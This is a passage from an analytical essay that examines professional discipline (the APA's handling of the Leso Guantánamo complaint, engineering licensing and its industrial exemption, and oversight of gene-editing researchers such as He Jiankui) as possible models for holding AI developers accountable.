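That year the association's president asked Behnke whether to open a case. Behnke told him, falsely, that Leso was not a member. The psychologist Trudy Bond filed a complaint in April 2007 and again in September, and the Ethics Office acknowledged it in February 2008. The office opened only a preliminary investigation. It wrote to Bond and Leso, searched the internet and waited for more documents to become public. It never questioned Banks or the other military psychologists whom its staff knew well.

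On 31 December 2013 the office told Bond that it had closed the complaint without bringing charges. The full Ethics Committee had never considered the case.

### The reasons for closing it

The letter to Bond listed six points in Leso's favour. He was early in his career. He had trained to provide health care and had not asked to work on interrogations. The military had no standard procedure for the role, and the association had no policy on interrogations until 2005. He was under pressure from the highest levels of the administration. He had sought advice, and he had argued for building rapport with prisoners instead of coercing them.

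Two months later, the American Psychological Association's board defended the decision in its *Statement by the APA Board of Directors* (2014). All six people who reviewed the record of about 2,000 pages had concluded that it did not support charges. The board added that people with access to classified material had found no wrongdoing by Leso.

Eidelson, a psychologist who had campaigned against the association's policy, answered each of these points in his commentary *No Cause for Action* (2015). The ethics code makes no exception for junior psychologists or for those who end up in a job they did not want. Leso sought advice from Banks on how to use harsh techniques, and there is no sign that they discussed ethics. Leso's memo did recommend starting with rapport, but it also set out what to do if rapport failed. Eidelson also asked who had carried out the classified reviews, and whether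 they knew the ethics code or had a stake in the answer.

APA Division 39 (2014), the association's section for psychoanalysts, had already made a similar protest. Its president, Frank Summers, compared using the lack of an interrogation policy as an excuse to excusing a psychologist for locking a patient in a closet on the grounds that the association has no policy on closets.

Eidelson is right about most of this. Youth, pressure and an unwanted posting are reasons to reduce a penalty, and a committee should weigh them after it has heard the charge. The strongest point for Leso is the memo's warning that harsh methods tend to produce bad information and that the harm might appear months or years later. Staff at the Ethics Office told Hoffman and his colleagues that they saw this as an attempt to act ethically in an impossible position. They may be right, but Leso still recommended the methods.

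Eidelson was less careful about the rules. They required the office to close a case if it had a reasonable basis to believe that nobody could prove a violation was more likely than not. He wrote as if the office had to open a case whenever a violation was more likely than not, which is harder on the accused. He also assumed that the duty to avoid harming clients, students "and others with whom they work" covered a prisoner. It probably should, but a lawyer for Leso would have contested that reading.

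The office's internal reasoning was worse than the reasons it gave publicly. Behnke's deputy wrote in a memo recommending closure that sleep deprivation, isolation and withholding food might not be cruel or degrading, depending on context, length and intensity. Hoffman and colleagues were not aware of the association ever admitting to this view, to Bond or to the public. Behnke had meanwhile been telling journalists that the association would act on the facts when it had them.

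### The state boards

Psychologists who wanted Leso punished also turned to New York State, which had licensed him. According to the ACLU's *CJA and NYCLU Petition Court for Order to Investigate*, the Center for Justice and Accountability, a human rights group, filed a complaint in July 2010 on behalf of Steven Reisner, a New York psychologist. The state's Office of Professional Discipline declined to investigate, arguing that it had no jurisdiction.

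According to *Open Letter to President Suzanne Bennett Johnson, American Psychological Association* (Bond and Reisner, 2012), the office decided that Leso had not been practising psychology under New York law because he had no therapist's relationship with the prisoners and the purpose of his work was to harm them. On that reasoning, a psychologist can lose his licence for treating a patient badly but not for setting out to hurt a prisoner. Reisner asked a court to order an investigation, but the court dismissed his case in 2011 because Leso had not harmed him personally. Al-Qahtani could have met that test, but he was imprisoned at Guantánamo.

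The state and the association also waited for each other. Reisner turned to New York because the association was taking so long, and the Ethics Office then suspended its review until New York had finished. Behnke told Hoffman's team that protecting the public was the state boards' job.

Complaints in two other states also failed. In early 2011, Ohio's board dismissed one against Larry James, Leso's successor at Guantánamo, saying only that it was unable to take formal action. A few weeks later, the Texas board dismissed a complaint against James Mitchell, a psychologist licensed in Texas who had helped design the CIA's interrogation programme, for lack of evidence.

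A licensing board therefore needs more than a licence to reach someone. It also has to regard what he did as part of the profession. (South Africa's council at least treated Basson's work for the military as a matter for the profession.)

### What the Hoffman review found

In late 2014, after the journalist James Risen published emails suggesting that the association had worked with the government on interrogation policy, the board hired David Hoffman of Sidley Austin to investigate. His team concluded that association officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the ethics rules no stricter than the department wanted.

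Their evidence includes how closely Behnke worked with Banks before, during and after the 2005 meeting, and a conflict of interest. Russ Newman, a senior association official who took part in the meeting, was married to Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo. Colleagues knew about the marriage and let both of them influence the process.

The association had a lot to gain from the department, which gave psychologists millions of dollars in grants and contracts and had trained some of them to prescribe drugs. In 2005 the department was also deciding how far psychologists and psychiatrists could take part in interrogations, and association officials wanted psychologists to have the leading role.

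Hoffman and his colleagues found that the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and chose not to ask, but not that they intended to support torture. They also did not accept the critics' theory about a 2002 change to the ethics code, which let psychologists follow the law or military orders when these conflicted with the code. The drafters had proposed the change in October 2000, mainly with subpoenas for patients' records in mind. The new code took effect in June 2003, too late to cover Leso's months at Guantánamo, but the change gave later interrogators a possible defence until the Council removed the provision in 2010.

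The review found a similar reluctance in other complaints. One concerned Michael Gelles, a Navy psychologist who had interviewed a sailor suspected of spying. The investigator recommended charges, and the office issued them in February 2002. Behnke then tried to stop the case and made himself the investigator while the original investigator was on leave. Bond and Reisner understood the committee to have cleared Gelles, who later sat on the 2005 task force.

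In James's case, a consultant to the office recommended closing the complaint because it contained no proof that James had used isolation. But under the rules, the only question was whether the alleged conduct would be unethical if proven.

When the association received a complaint about Mitchell in 2005, its staff found three members named James Mitchell but did not check whether any of them was the subject of the complaint. One was, and he resigned from the association nine months later with the complaint still pending.

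An association more willing to punish probably would not have deterred Mitchell. The company Mitchell ran with a fellow psychologist, Bruce Jessen, received $81 million from the CIA, according to Eidelson. The association could only threaten to expel him, and he gave up his membership anyway. In the basic model, G far exceeded L. Leso had less to gain, but he was an officer under orders, and the Army could do far more to him than the association could.

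Behnke, Newman, Banks, Dunivin and James, all named in the review, rejected its findings and in 2017 sued the association, Hoffman and his firm for defamation. They argued that the military had already banned abusive interrogation by the time the task force met, and that Hoffman had omitted the policies banning it. If they are right, the officials who aligned the association's rules with the department's had a better motive than Hoffman attributed to them, but that would not explain why the Ethics Office failed to check which James Mitchell it had.

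### The ban of 2015

On 7 August 2015, four weeks after the association released the review, the Council voted 156 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. According to the American Psychological Association's *APA's Council Bans Psychologist Participation in National Security Interrogations* (2015), psychologists "shall not conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" them. The ban covers work for private contractors and forbids advice on conditions of confinement that might make such an interrogation easier.

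This was a much better rule than the one from 2005, because a psychologist breaks it just by being in the room. The old wording required somebody to decide whether a technique amounted to cruel or degrading treatment, often based on classified facts.

The Pentagon complied with the ban. At the end of 2015 General John Kelly, who headed the military command responsible for Guantánamo, ordered psychologists there to withdraw from a wide range of work with detainees. But in January 2016 the Pentagon asked the association to reconsider. The rules also kept military psychologists from treating detainees, and in 2018 the Council voted down a proposal to let them resume.

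So a collective rule changed in months what years of complaints against individuals had not, most likely because the employer now had to choose whether to keep giving orders that the profession had publicly condemned. In the complaint against Leso, a committee had to decide whether to ruin one officer's reputation over orders he had received from that employer, the Defense Department.

Fear of losing licences may have played a part, but probably a small one. Bond and Reisner wrote that most states follow the association on ethics, but Pope (2018) pointed out in *The American Psychological Association Outsources Adjudication of Ethics Complaints* that many boards have not adopted its current code. New York had already decided that this kind of work was not psychology. The department seems to have wanted respectability from the association. Its officials would hardly have taken such trouble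 over the wording in 2005 if they had not valued the association's approval.

There are good reasons not to make too much of this success. President Obama had banned abusive interrogation in January 2009, so by 2015 the department was giving up far less than it would have in 2003. Hoffman and his colleagues noticed that the association's resistance to reform faded around the time Obama took office. An earlier collective rule also seems to have achieved little. In 2008 the association's members voted to bar psychologists from places that hold people in violation of international law, but the rule didn't specify which places those were, and the government was never going to name Guantánamo as one. Psychologists were still working there seven years later.

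The psychiatrists' experience is more discouraging. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association declared that its members should no longer assist with interrogations. According to Eidelson, the Defense Department announced soon afterwards that psychologists would continue in the role. The psychiatrists' refusal had shifted the work to psychologists. The psychologists' 2015 ban had more effect partly because the psychiatrists had already refused, and the department had no third profession with the same standing to turn to.

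The ban did not lead to more discipline either. When Eidelson wrote in 2015, no American psychologist had been sanctioned for abusing detainees in the "war on terror". However, three senior officials of the association left their jobs after the review.

### Associations that stopped judging complaints

In 2018 the association largely stopped judging complaints. It now accepts one only if no other body can hear it, because governments and other institutions have powers of investigation that it lacks. Pope, who had resigned from the association ten years earlier over its stance on ethics and the law, saw that a complaint about a psychologist at a place like Guantánamo could now go to an inspector general or up the military chain of command, and a complaint about a company's psychologist could go to the company. The change left employers with much of the enforcement of the ban, which was the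 profession's strictest rule about an employer.

Other associations have moved the same way. According to *Ethics Committees Reimagined*, most complaints about psychiatrists now go to licensing boards, and the psychiatrists' association has gradually turned from sanctions to education. The Canadian Psychological Association's *Rules and Procedures for Dealing with Reports of Unethical Behaviour* leaves investigations to bodies with the legal mandate and resources to do so. This often makes sense for psychologists and psychiatrists who have patients, because a board can do more than an association. But it works poorly when boards refuse to regard the work in question as part of the profession.

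The American Anthropological Association stopped judging ethics complaints much earlier. A commission that reviewed its ethics statements in the mid-1990s advised it to concentrate on education instead, and its 1998 code stated that it does not adjudicate claims of unethical behaviour. Anthropologists need neither a licence nor membership to work, so the association had little to threaten them with, and there is no licensing board to take over complaints.

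The American Anthropological Association could still condemn a whole programme. In 2007 its executive board publicly disapproved of the Human Terrain System, in which the US Army sent social scientists to Iraq and Afghanistan to advise its commanders about local people. The Army kept the programme going until 2014. Many of the social scientists it hired were not anthropologists, so the Army could do without the association's approval.

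## Engineers who work for companies without a licence

Unlike the anthropologists' association, which had no licence to take away, the engineering board in every US state can revoke the licence of an engineer who endangers the public. But most American engineers don't have a licence, since state laws exempt many of those who work for companies, utilities or the government. In this respect engineers resemble AI researchers more than doctors do. They also depend on employers much as AI researchers do, because hardly anyone can build an aircraft or a gas network without a large company.

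### What only a licensed engineer may do

*A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (Swenty and Swenty, 2023) traces the first licensing law to Wyoming in 1907, where the state engineer was tired of inaccurate maps submitted with applications for irrigation permits. The American Society of Civil Engineers preferred self-regulation and helped defeat similar bills in four other states between 1909 and 1911. A dam failure in California in 1928 and a gas explosion in Texas in 1937 persuaded more legislatures to act, and by 1950 every state had a licensing law.

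To get a licence, an engineer must normally earn an accredited degree, pass a general exam, gain four years of experience and pass a second exam in their branch of engineering. The council of state licensing boards, NCEES, sets both exams. According to NCEES's *Squared* (2026), 29,838 people took the second exam in the year to September 2025, about 63% of them in civil engineering, whose engineers design roads, bridges and water systems.

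The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licence holders, explains in *The Future of Professional Engineering* (2018) that only a licensed engineer may submit engineering plans to a public authority for approval or put a seal on work for a client. The seal is a stamp that identifies the engineer, and by using it she takes responsibility for the plans. Where the law requires a seal, a company can't go ahead until it finds a licensed engineer who will put her licence at risk. Strümke and colleagues hoped a binding code would give AI developers this protection.

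Engineers can lose their licences over drawings they seal. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and of his project engineer, Daniel Duncan. A state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

### The industrial exemption

An industrial exemption is a rule in state law that lets engineers employed by companies work without a licence. Swenty and Swenty date the companies' campaign for such rules to 1940, but NCEES has opposed the exemption since 1937, so the idea must be a little older than the campaign. Companies asked to be exempted from the licensing laws rather than opposing them, and legislatures mostly agreed. According to Bracken's article for Florida's engineering board, the companies argued that the public didn't need licensing if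 a firm took responsibility for its engineers' work and was liable for their negligence.

Swenty and Swenty read the licensing laws and rules in force in January 2023 and found an average of 13.7 exemptions per state, from three in Arkansas to 26 in Virginia. The number of exemptions is a poor guide to how many engineers they cover, since some are as narrow as one state's exemption for golf course designers. The kinds of employer exempted are more informative.

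| Who may work without a licence | States |
|---|---|
| Engineers in manufacturing | 38 |
| Engineers in defence, space or aerospace | 38 |
| Employees of private utilities | 32 |
| Employees of telephone and interstate communications companies | 31 |
| People in research and development | 15 |

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has one of the broader exemptions. Except in civil engineering, its licensing law exempts work that manufacturers, utilities, research and development companies and other industrial corporations do on their own products and services. Even if California classified training an AI model as engineering, the labs' employees would probably still not need a licence.

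According to NSPE, federal courts have long held that state licensing laws do not bind the federal government, so states cannot require its engineers to be licensed either. The Army Corps of Engineers nevertheless requires a licence for its senior posts, which shows that an employer can choose to put its own staff under a licensing board's authority.

In 1978, only 30% of the roughly one million practising engineers in the United States had a licence. A more recent share is harder to find. PDH-Pro's *How Many Engineers are Licensed in the United States*, a page from a seller of training courses, cites an NCEES count of 494,542 licences held by engineers in their home states in 2022. If the country has about 1.7 million engineers, a rough figure that excludes software developers, that makes the share 29%. Excluding retired engineers who keep their licences would lower it.

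A board cannot punish the other 70% or so by taking away a licence, because they don't have one. An engineer in an exempt job can choose to get a licence, but she then takes on a risk of losing it that her unlicensed colleagues don't face. If she refuses a dangerous task, her employer can give it to one of them. The exemption therefore removes most of the protection that a licence offers her.

Some engineering societies also defend the exemption. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, objected to the burden of keeping licences in several states with different continuing education requirements. It offered to reconsider if most boards made it easier to transfer a licence. Its objection is to paperwork, most of which a national licence would remove.

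The argument from liability is better, because a company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. But liability leaves the individual engineer with little at stake, and the argument is weakest where an accident could cost more than the company is worth.

Critics of the exemption can also overstate its effects. Swenty and Swenty call it a significant factor in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters had overruled engineers who argued against launching in the cold. Licences would have helped only if the launch had also required an engineer's seal.

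### Boards and societies

State boards and engineering societies are separate, and an engineer can belong to a society without holding a licence. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) teaches engineers what its code requires by publishing opinions on ethical questions, usually based on anonymous cases.

Engineering has no federal register of penalties like the one for doctors, so nobody can rank its boards as Oshel and Steinbrook ranked the medical ones. But the exemption limits even a diligent board. If engineering boards took serious action against their licensees as often as medical boards do, at 0.81 actions per 1,000 a year, the rate across all engineers would be only 0.24 per 1,000, because 30% of engineers are licensed.

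The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has more than 400,000 members worldwide, including many computer scientists. According to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*, a review committee investigates reports of misconduct, and penalties go up to termination of membership. The number of expulsions is hard to establish because IEEE's board decides case by case whether to announce a penalty. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension for violating a part of the code that covers how members treat other people, not whether what they build is safe.

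### The Bay Area Rapid Transit engineers

The IEEE has also tried to protect engineers from their employers. Its best-known attempt concerned Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, who worked for the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART), the public body building a commuter railway around San Francisco. Westinghouse had a $26 million contract to supply the trains' automatic control system.

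In *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Unger reconstructs the story from more than 40 documents. Starting in 1969, Hjortsvang warned his superiors in writing about the control system. He predicted that it would fail and stop a train every three and a half hours. Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, sent similar memos and was told not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer, complained about the supervision of installation and testing, also without success.

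In late 1971 the three engineers went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors, who took their concerns to the other directors and the press. The board sided with management by a large majority in February 1972. Management worked out who had gone to Helix and, in early March, told them to resign or be fired. They refused, and BART fired them without written reasons.

On 2 October, three weeks after the railway opened, a short circuit in a transistor corrupted a speed command, and a train accelerated when it should have slowed down. It overran the station at Fremont, and several passengers were injured. A panel of engineers appointed by the state senate later confirmed that the control system's design was below standard.

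Bruder had a licence, but it did not protect his job. Before the board's vote he had phoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers, NSPE's state affiliate. Members of its local chapter investigated and agreed with the three engineers, and the society sent a critical report to the state senate. According to Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, some of the society's officers, including the president, then charged the chapter with unethical behaviour under a rule against criticising other engineers.

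The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter. But by the end of 1972 the society had dropped out of the dispute, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the engineering firms running the project. In *Ethical professionals without support* (1974), Roy Anderson, one of the chapter's investigators, asked whether engineering societies could protect members who speak up for public safety. His answer, according to the abstract, was "probably no".

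The people a profession should restrain can therefore gain control of its power to punish. The officers used an ethics rule against engineers who had exposed a danger, and failed only because other officers disagreed. If employees of frontier labs filled a computing society's ethics committee, they could use a rule against harming colleagues' reputations to punish members who expose dangers.

The IEEE took up the case after its committee on the social implications of technology published an account of it in 1973. It could not order BART to rehire the engineers, but it filed a brief in their $885,000 lawsuit, without taking a side on the facts. The IEEE argued that every engineer's employment contract contains an implied promise to protect public safety, so an employer who fires an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract.

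Soon after the IEEE filed the brief in January 1975, BART offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000, and the three engineers accepted. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* credits the brief for the settlement. The timing supports that, but Unger adds that the engineers were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. They got less than a tenth of what they had asked for. Because they settled, the court never ruled on the IEEE's argument, and the next engineer in their position had no precedent to rely on.

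In 1978 the IEEE set up a procedure for members to ask for help if their employers retaliated against them for acting ethically. In its three major cases before 2005, help came only after the employer had fired the engineer, according to ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics and Gaps*.

The IEEE later barred its ethics committee from giving members such advice and support. ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers* recounts that one volunteer discovered this in 2015 and began a campaign to reverse it. The IEEE's ethics reporting line does not accept reports about members' employers. It advises members who need help with an employer to seek their own counsel or consult the employer.

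### The Merrimack Valley explosions

The exemption was narrowed only after a disaster. On 13 September 2018, gas at far too high a pressure flowed into homes in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts. The fires and explosions killed one person, sent at least 21 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, explained the cause two months later in *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018).

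The local network had 14 regulator stations, which cut the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about half a pound before the gas reached customers. The regulators measured the pressure in the network through sensing lines connected to the mains. Columbia Gas was replacing an old cast-iron main that still had sensing lines attached, but its plans for the work did not mention them. When workers disconnected the old main, the pressure inside it fell. In response, the regulators opened further and eventually let high-pressure gas flow freely into the neighbourhood.

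The field engineer who drew up the plans had no licence. He had not looked at the drawings that showed the sensing lines, and he knew little about what would happen if the lines stopped working. Two departments approved his work, but he didn't think it affected the department that had the maps, so that department never reviewed the plans. Massachusetts exempted utilities from its licensing law, so no licensed engineer had to seal the plans, and the engineering board had no licence to revoke afterwards.

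The NTSB believed that a review by every department, along with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. It recommended that Massachusetts end the exemption for utilities. The review was probably more important than the seal, because a licensed engineer who hadn't seen the maps could also have missed the lines. But an engineer whose licence depended on the plans would have had a stronger reason to ask for the maps.

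The recommendation was also less independent than it looks. Boykin (2019) reports in *Emergency Response*, an article in NSPE's magazine, that the agency's staff discussed licensing with NSPE for several weeks and received its position statement against exemptions. NSPE's members stood to gain work from the change.

Massachusetts Governor Charlie Baker sent the legislature a bill six days after the NTSB adopted its report, citing the recommendation in his letter (Baker (2018), in *An Act to Ensure the Safety and Soundness*). He signed the final version on 31 December, 109 days after the explosions.

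The law, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Further Providing for the Safety of the Commonwealth's Natural Gas* (2018), left most of the industrial exemption in place. It requires a licensed engineer's stamp only on plans for gas companies' work that "could pose a material risk to public safety". The state's utilities department decides which work that is. The gas company keeps the stamped plans, and the department can audit them. According to ACEC/MA, an association of engineering firms, the department did not finish its rules until September 2021, so it took almost three years to settle which work in a single industry needed a stamp.

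Other states have been slower to act. In October 2019 the NTSB (2019) asked the 31 states that still exempted natural gas projects to end the exemption. An AP report published by CBS News, *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions*, quoted a complaint that every state requires a licence to cut hair. APGA (2019), a gas industry association, accepted that qualified people should check plans that affect safety but denied that a licence was the only way to prove they were qualified.

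NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020) reported that by early 2020 Virginia's engineering board had drafted a change to the law and Maine had formed a three-person subcommittee to write a reply. NSPE's *New York Lawmakers Aim to End PE Exemption* reported that New York's senate had passed a bill to end the exemption there. Yet three years later, Swenty and Swenty found exemptions for employees of private utilities in 32 states. That count can't be compared directly with the NTSB's, since a state can require a stamp on gas plans and exempt other utility work, but it is no evidence that states were generally ending the exemption.

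### Why software stayed outside

Texas began to license software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, came out against licensing the following year. It considered licensing premature and doubted that licences would make software more reliable. In 2000 it withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE's Computer Society to define what a software engineer should know, because the project had become too closely tied to licensing.

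The ACM had a good argument against testing competence. An exam can certify that a structural engineer knows how to keep a bridge standing because engineers largely agree on how to do it. Software engineers had no comparable body of knowledge in 2000, and AI researchers do not yet have reliable methods for making a powerful model safe. But even without a good exam, a board could still punish a developer for faking a test result or hiding a known danger.

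NCEES introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and withdrew it after April 2019 because only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. Most employers did not require a licence, so programmers had little reason to spend years getting one. A licence was also hard to get, because candidates normally need four years' experience under a licensed engineer and hardly any programmers worked under one.

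The closest remaining exam is in computer engineering, which NCEES lists as a branch of electrical engineering. In the year to September 2025, 26 people took it and about 14 passed. Even if all 14 went to work at frontier labs, they would make no difference to a board's reach.

Canada relies more on controlling who can use the title. Its provinces generally reserve the word "engineer" for licence holders, and Alberta's engineering regulator went to court to stop technology companies from calling unlicensed employees software engineers. The companies complained that the restriction made it harder to compete for staff with firms elsewhere. In November 2023 a judge refused the regulator an injunction, finding that the employees were not practising engineering. By the end of the year the province had changed its law to let software engineers use the title without a licence.

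A victory in court would have given Alberta's regulator little control over the work. The companies could have called the same people developers and continued as before. OpenAI and Anthropic already call many of their researchers "members of technical staff", so a rule about who may use the word "engineer" would not affect those researchers. A law to license AI developers would have to cover training a model, whatever the job title, and apply to employees as well as to people who offer their services to the public.

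## Biologists, research funders and the move to private money

Biologists, like AI developers, can work in a laboratory without a licence. But most academic biologists in the United States depend on grants, especially from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Funders can attach conditions to these grants, and biologists have also tried several times to restrain their own field. This makes biology a good test of the last of the six conditions, that a barred researcher has no way round the penalty.

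### Asilomar and the grant rules

In July 1974 a group of American biologists published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They worried that a modified bacterium could escape and spread disease. In February 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre in California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. An NIH advisory committee first met immediately afterwards, and in June 1976 NIH turned the scientists' ideas into guidelines. The guidelines also temporarily ruled out a few experiments, such as deliberately releasing a modified organism into the environment.

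NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants rather than by regulation, so a biologist who ignored them risked her funding, while a company or a researcher with other funding had no duty to follow them. NIH funded most of the American research in question, but far from all of it. It later invited companies to comply voluntarily. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone within its borders. OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom* points out that the Asilomar ideas were meant for academic research, and that standards for the biotechnology industry's products came only later.

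The pause was an easy case for self-restraint. It lasted about seven months, rivals were waiting too, and everyone expected to get most of the experiments back. In the basic model, G was small, but it grew once there was money to be made. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make insulin in bacteria had to take its work to a high-security military laboratory in England to satisfy the rules on human DNA. Genentech, a young company that the guidelines did not bind, used synthetic genes and made the insulin first.

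### Martin Cline

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was the first scientist known to have tried genetic engineering on people. In the summer of 1980 he treated two women with an inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy, by altering some of their bone marrow cells and putting them back. UCLA's review committee had not approved the experiment. An Israeli committee had approved a version without recombinant DNA, and Cline maintained that the difference was a technical detail.

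By 8 September 1980, NIH was asking UCLA about Cline's experiment, a month before the public knew of it. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that in October UCLA had asked Cline to step down temporarily as chief of its hematology and oncology division. He later gave up the post permanently and lost several federal grants, but kept his professorship.

Cline's case comes closer to meeting all six conditions than any other so far. The rule that he needed approval was clear, somebody told NIH within about two months, and NIH was willing to act. Going abroad did not help him either, because the grant terms covered his work in Israel as well as in Los Angeles. A state medical board would have struggled to act on what he did in Israel.

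Losing grants was a heavy penalty for Cline because an academic studying blood diseases in 1980 had few other sources of money. It is harder to tell whether this deterred anyone else. NIH's committee extended its reviews to gene therapy, and no researcher is known to have copied him before the first approved American trial began in 1990. But his treatment hadn't helped his patients, so others had little reason to copy it.

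### He Jiankui and the people who knew

He Jiankui (He is the surname) was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to edit human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Such edits are heritable, meaning the children can pass them on to their own children. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child followed. According to Wikipedia's *He Jiankui*, he had raised the money himself to avoid oversight by the government and his university.

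Cohen (2019), in *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’*, reported that a public relations specialist hired by He Jiankui counted about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing. Greely (2019), a Stanford law professor, named seven academics who had talked to He about editing embryos. All seven said they had discouraged him, and a few had known about the pregnancies for months. One was the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who received an email from He in April 2018 titled "Success!". Mello objected that He was risking the child's health and said he would "rather not be kept in the loop". But Mello remained an adviser to He's company, according to Newser's *US Nobelist Knew About Gene-Edited Babies*, which drew on emails obtained by the Associated Press.

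SUSTech said it had known nothing about the gene-edited babies experiment. Francis Collins, then NIH director, considered speaking up an ethical responsibility rather than a legal one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018). An American hospital that bars a doctor for more than 30 days must tell a federal register, but a biologist who hears about a colleague's secret experiment has no such duty and no obvious place to report it, so dozens of people can see a violation without any of them speaking up.

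The threat of disgrace did not deter He Jiankui. An international summit had declared in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so he could easily have known what his colleagues thought. But he hired a publicist, so he probably expected to become famous.

Journals could do even less to deter embryo editing. In 2015 Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-sen University was the first to report using CRISPR on human embryos. Leading Western journals rejected his paper, partly on ethical grounds, and an obscure English-language journal in Beijing published it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018). Journals also rejected He Jiankui's paper about the twins. The CRISPR Journal retracted his essay on the ethics of embryo editing because he had not disclosed his own experiments, but the twins were several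 months old by then.

### Telling exclusion from prison

Chinese authorities suspended He Jiankui's research within days of the announcement, and SUSTech dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice because he had no doctor's licence. The authorities also barred him for life from working in fertility services and from publicly funded research.

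He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and within months was applying for Chinese government money for a DNA synthesiser, according to the South China Morning Post's *He Jiankui, creator of world’s first gene-edited babies, seeks Chinese government funding* (2022). The next year a reporter found him in a mostly empty coworking office outside Beijing (NPR's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023)). By 2024 he was living on donations from Chinese and American companies that he would not name, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *In his own words* (2024). He had refused offers to pay for him to continue in countries with lax rules, and said he would much rather return to a university.

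The sources disagree about how far He Jiankui's career has recovered. In 2025 he told Connolly, writing in The Spectator, that he had a new laboratory in Beijing with Chinese investors. But according to a news item collected by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group opposed to heritable editing, he admitted that he had no laboratory there, despite posting photographs that suggested otherwise. The admission is more credible because he had reason to exaggerate his recovery. *The outcast gene-editor*, a New York Times profile carried by the Bangkok Post, described him as "neither silenced nor fully rehabilitated".

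Exclusion by other scientists deprived He Jiankui of a university career and, it seems, a proper laboratory, but it did not cut off his income. The state is more likely than other scientists to have kept him from starting another edited pregnancy. It took away his passport and made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. He told Connolly that he would not implant one again until it was legal and society had accepted it. He could be saying that for effect, but it fits his refusal of the offers from abroad.

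Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Texas, is a cleaner test of professional exclusion because no court tried him. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Deem had regularly received data about the research subjects during the gene-editing trial, which he denies through his lawyers. Williams noted in an update to *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* that Rice conducted an ethics investigation and Deem left the university. So exclusion can end a job even without prison. However, Stanford cleared the three of its academics who had known about the plan or suspected it. Scientists who hear of a similar plan will have learned that helping is dangerous but keeping quiet is fairly safe.

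Employers also tend to act only after the harm is public. In November 2026, CBS News relayed a Chinese state media report that a scientist had lost his job over the death of a six-year-old girl the previous year (*6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*, 2026). She had received an experimental gene-editing treatment for a condition that did not threaten her life.

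### The embryo editing companies

He Jiankui had to hide his project from his university, but the founders who took up heritable editing in 2025 had no university overseeing them. When Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, launched what became Manhattan Genomics, NPR (2025) described it as the first company to publicly announce plans to try to create gene-edited babies. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* and Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported most of what has happened since.

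| Company | Led by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Chase Denecke | Ran out of money and stopped work in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics | Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli | Opened in August 2025 and closed after about four months, when the founders fell out |
| Preventive | Lucas Harrington | Emerged in October 2025 with $30 million |
| Origin Genomics | Cathy Tie | Opened in March 2026 and was testing its technology on cells in September |

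Preventive's backers include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A typical NIH project grant provides roughly $600,000 a year, so $30 million would replace one for 50 years. Threatening to withhold such a grant would therefore put almost no pressure on a researcher with backers like these.

NIH could not make that threat here anyway. Congress forbids federal funding of research with human embryos, so embryo editors had no federal grant to lose even before the startups arrived. A rider to the yearly spending bills does bind companies. It stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial of an edited embryo, which effectively makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one in the United States. But editing embryos in the laboratory with private money is legal, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted in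 Jewish World Review.

### Calls for a boycott

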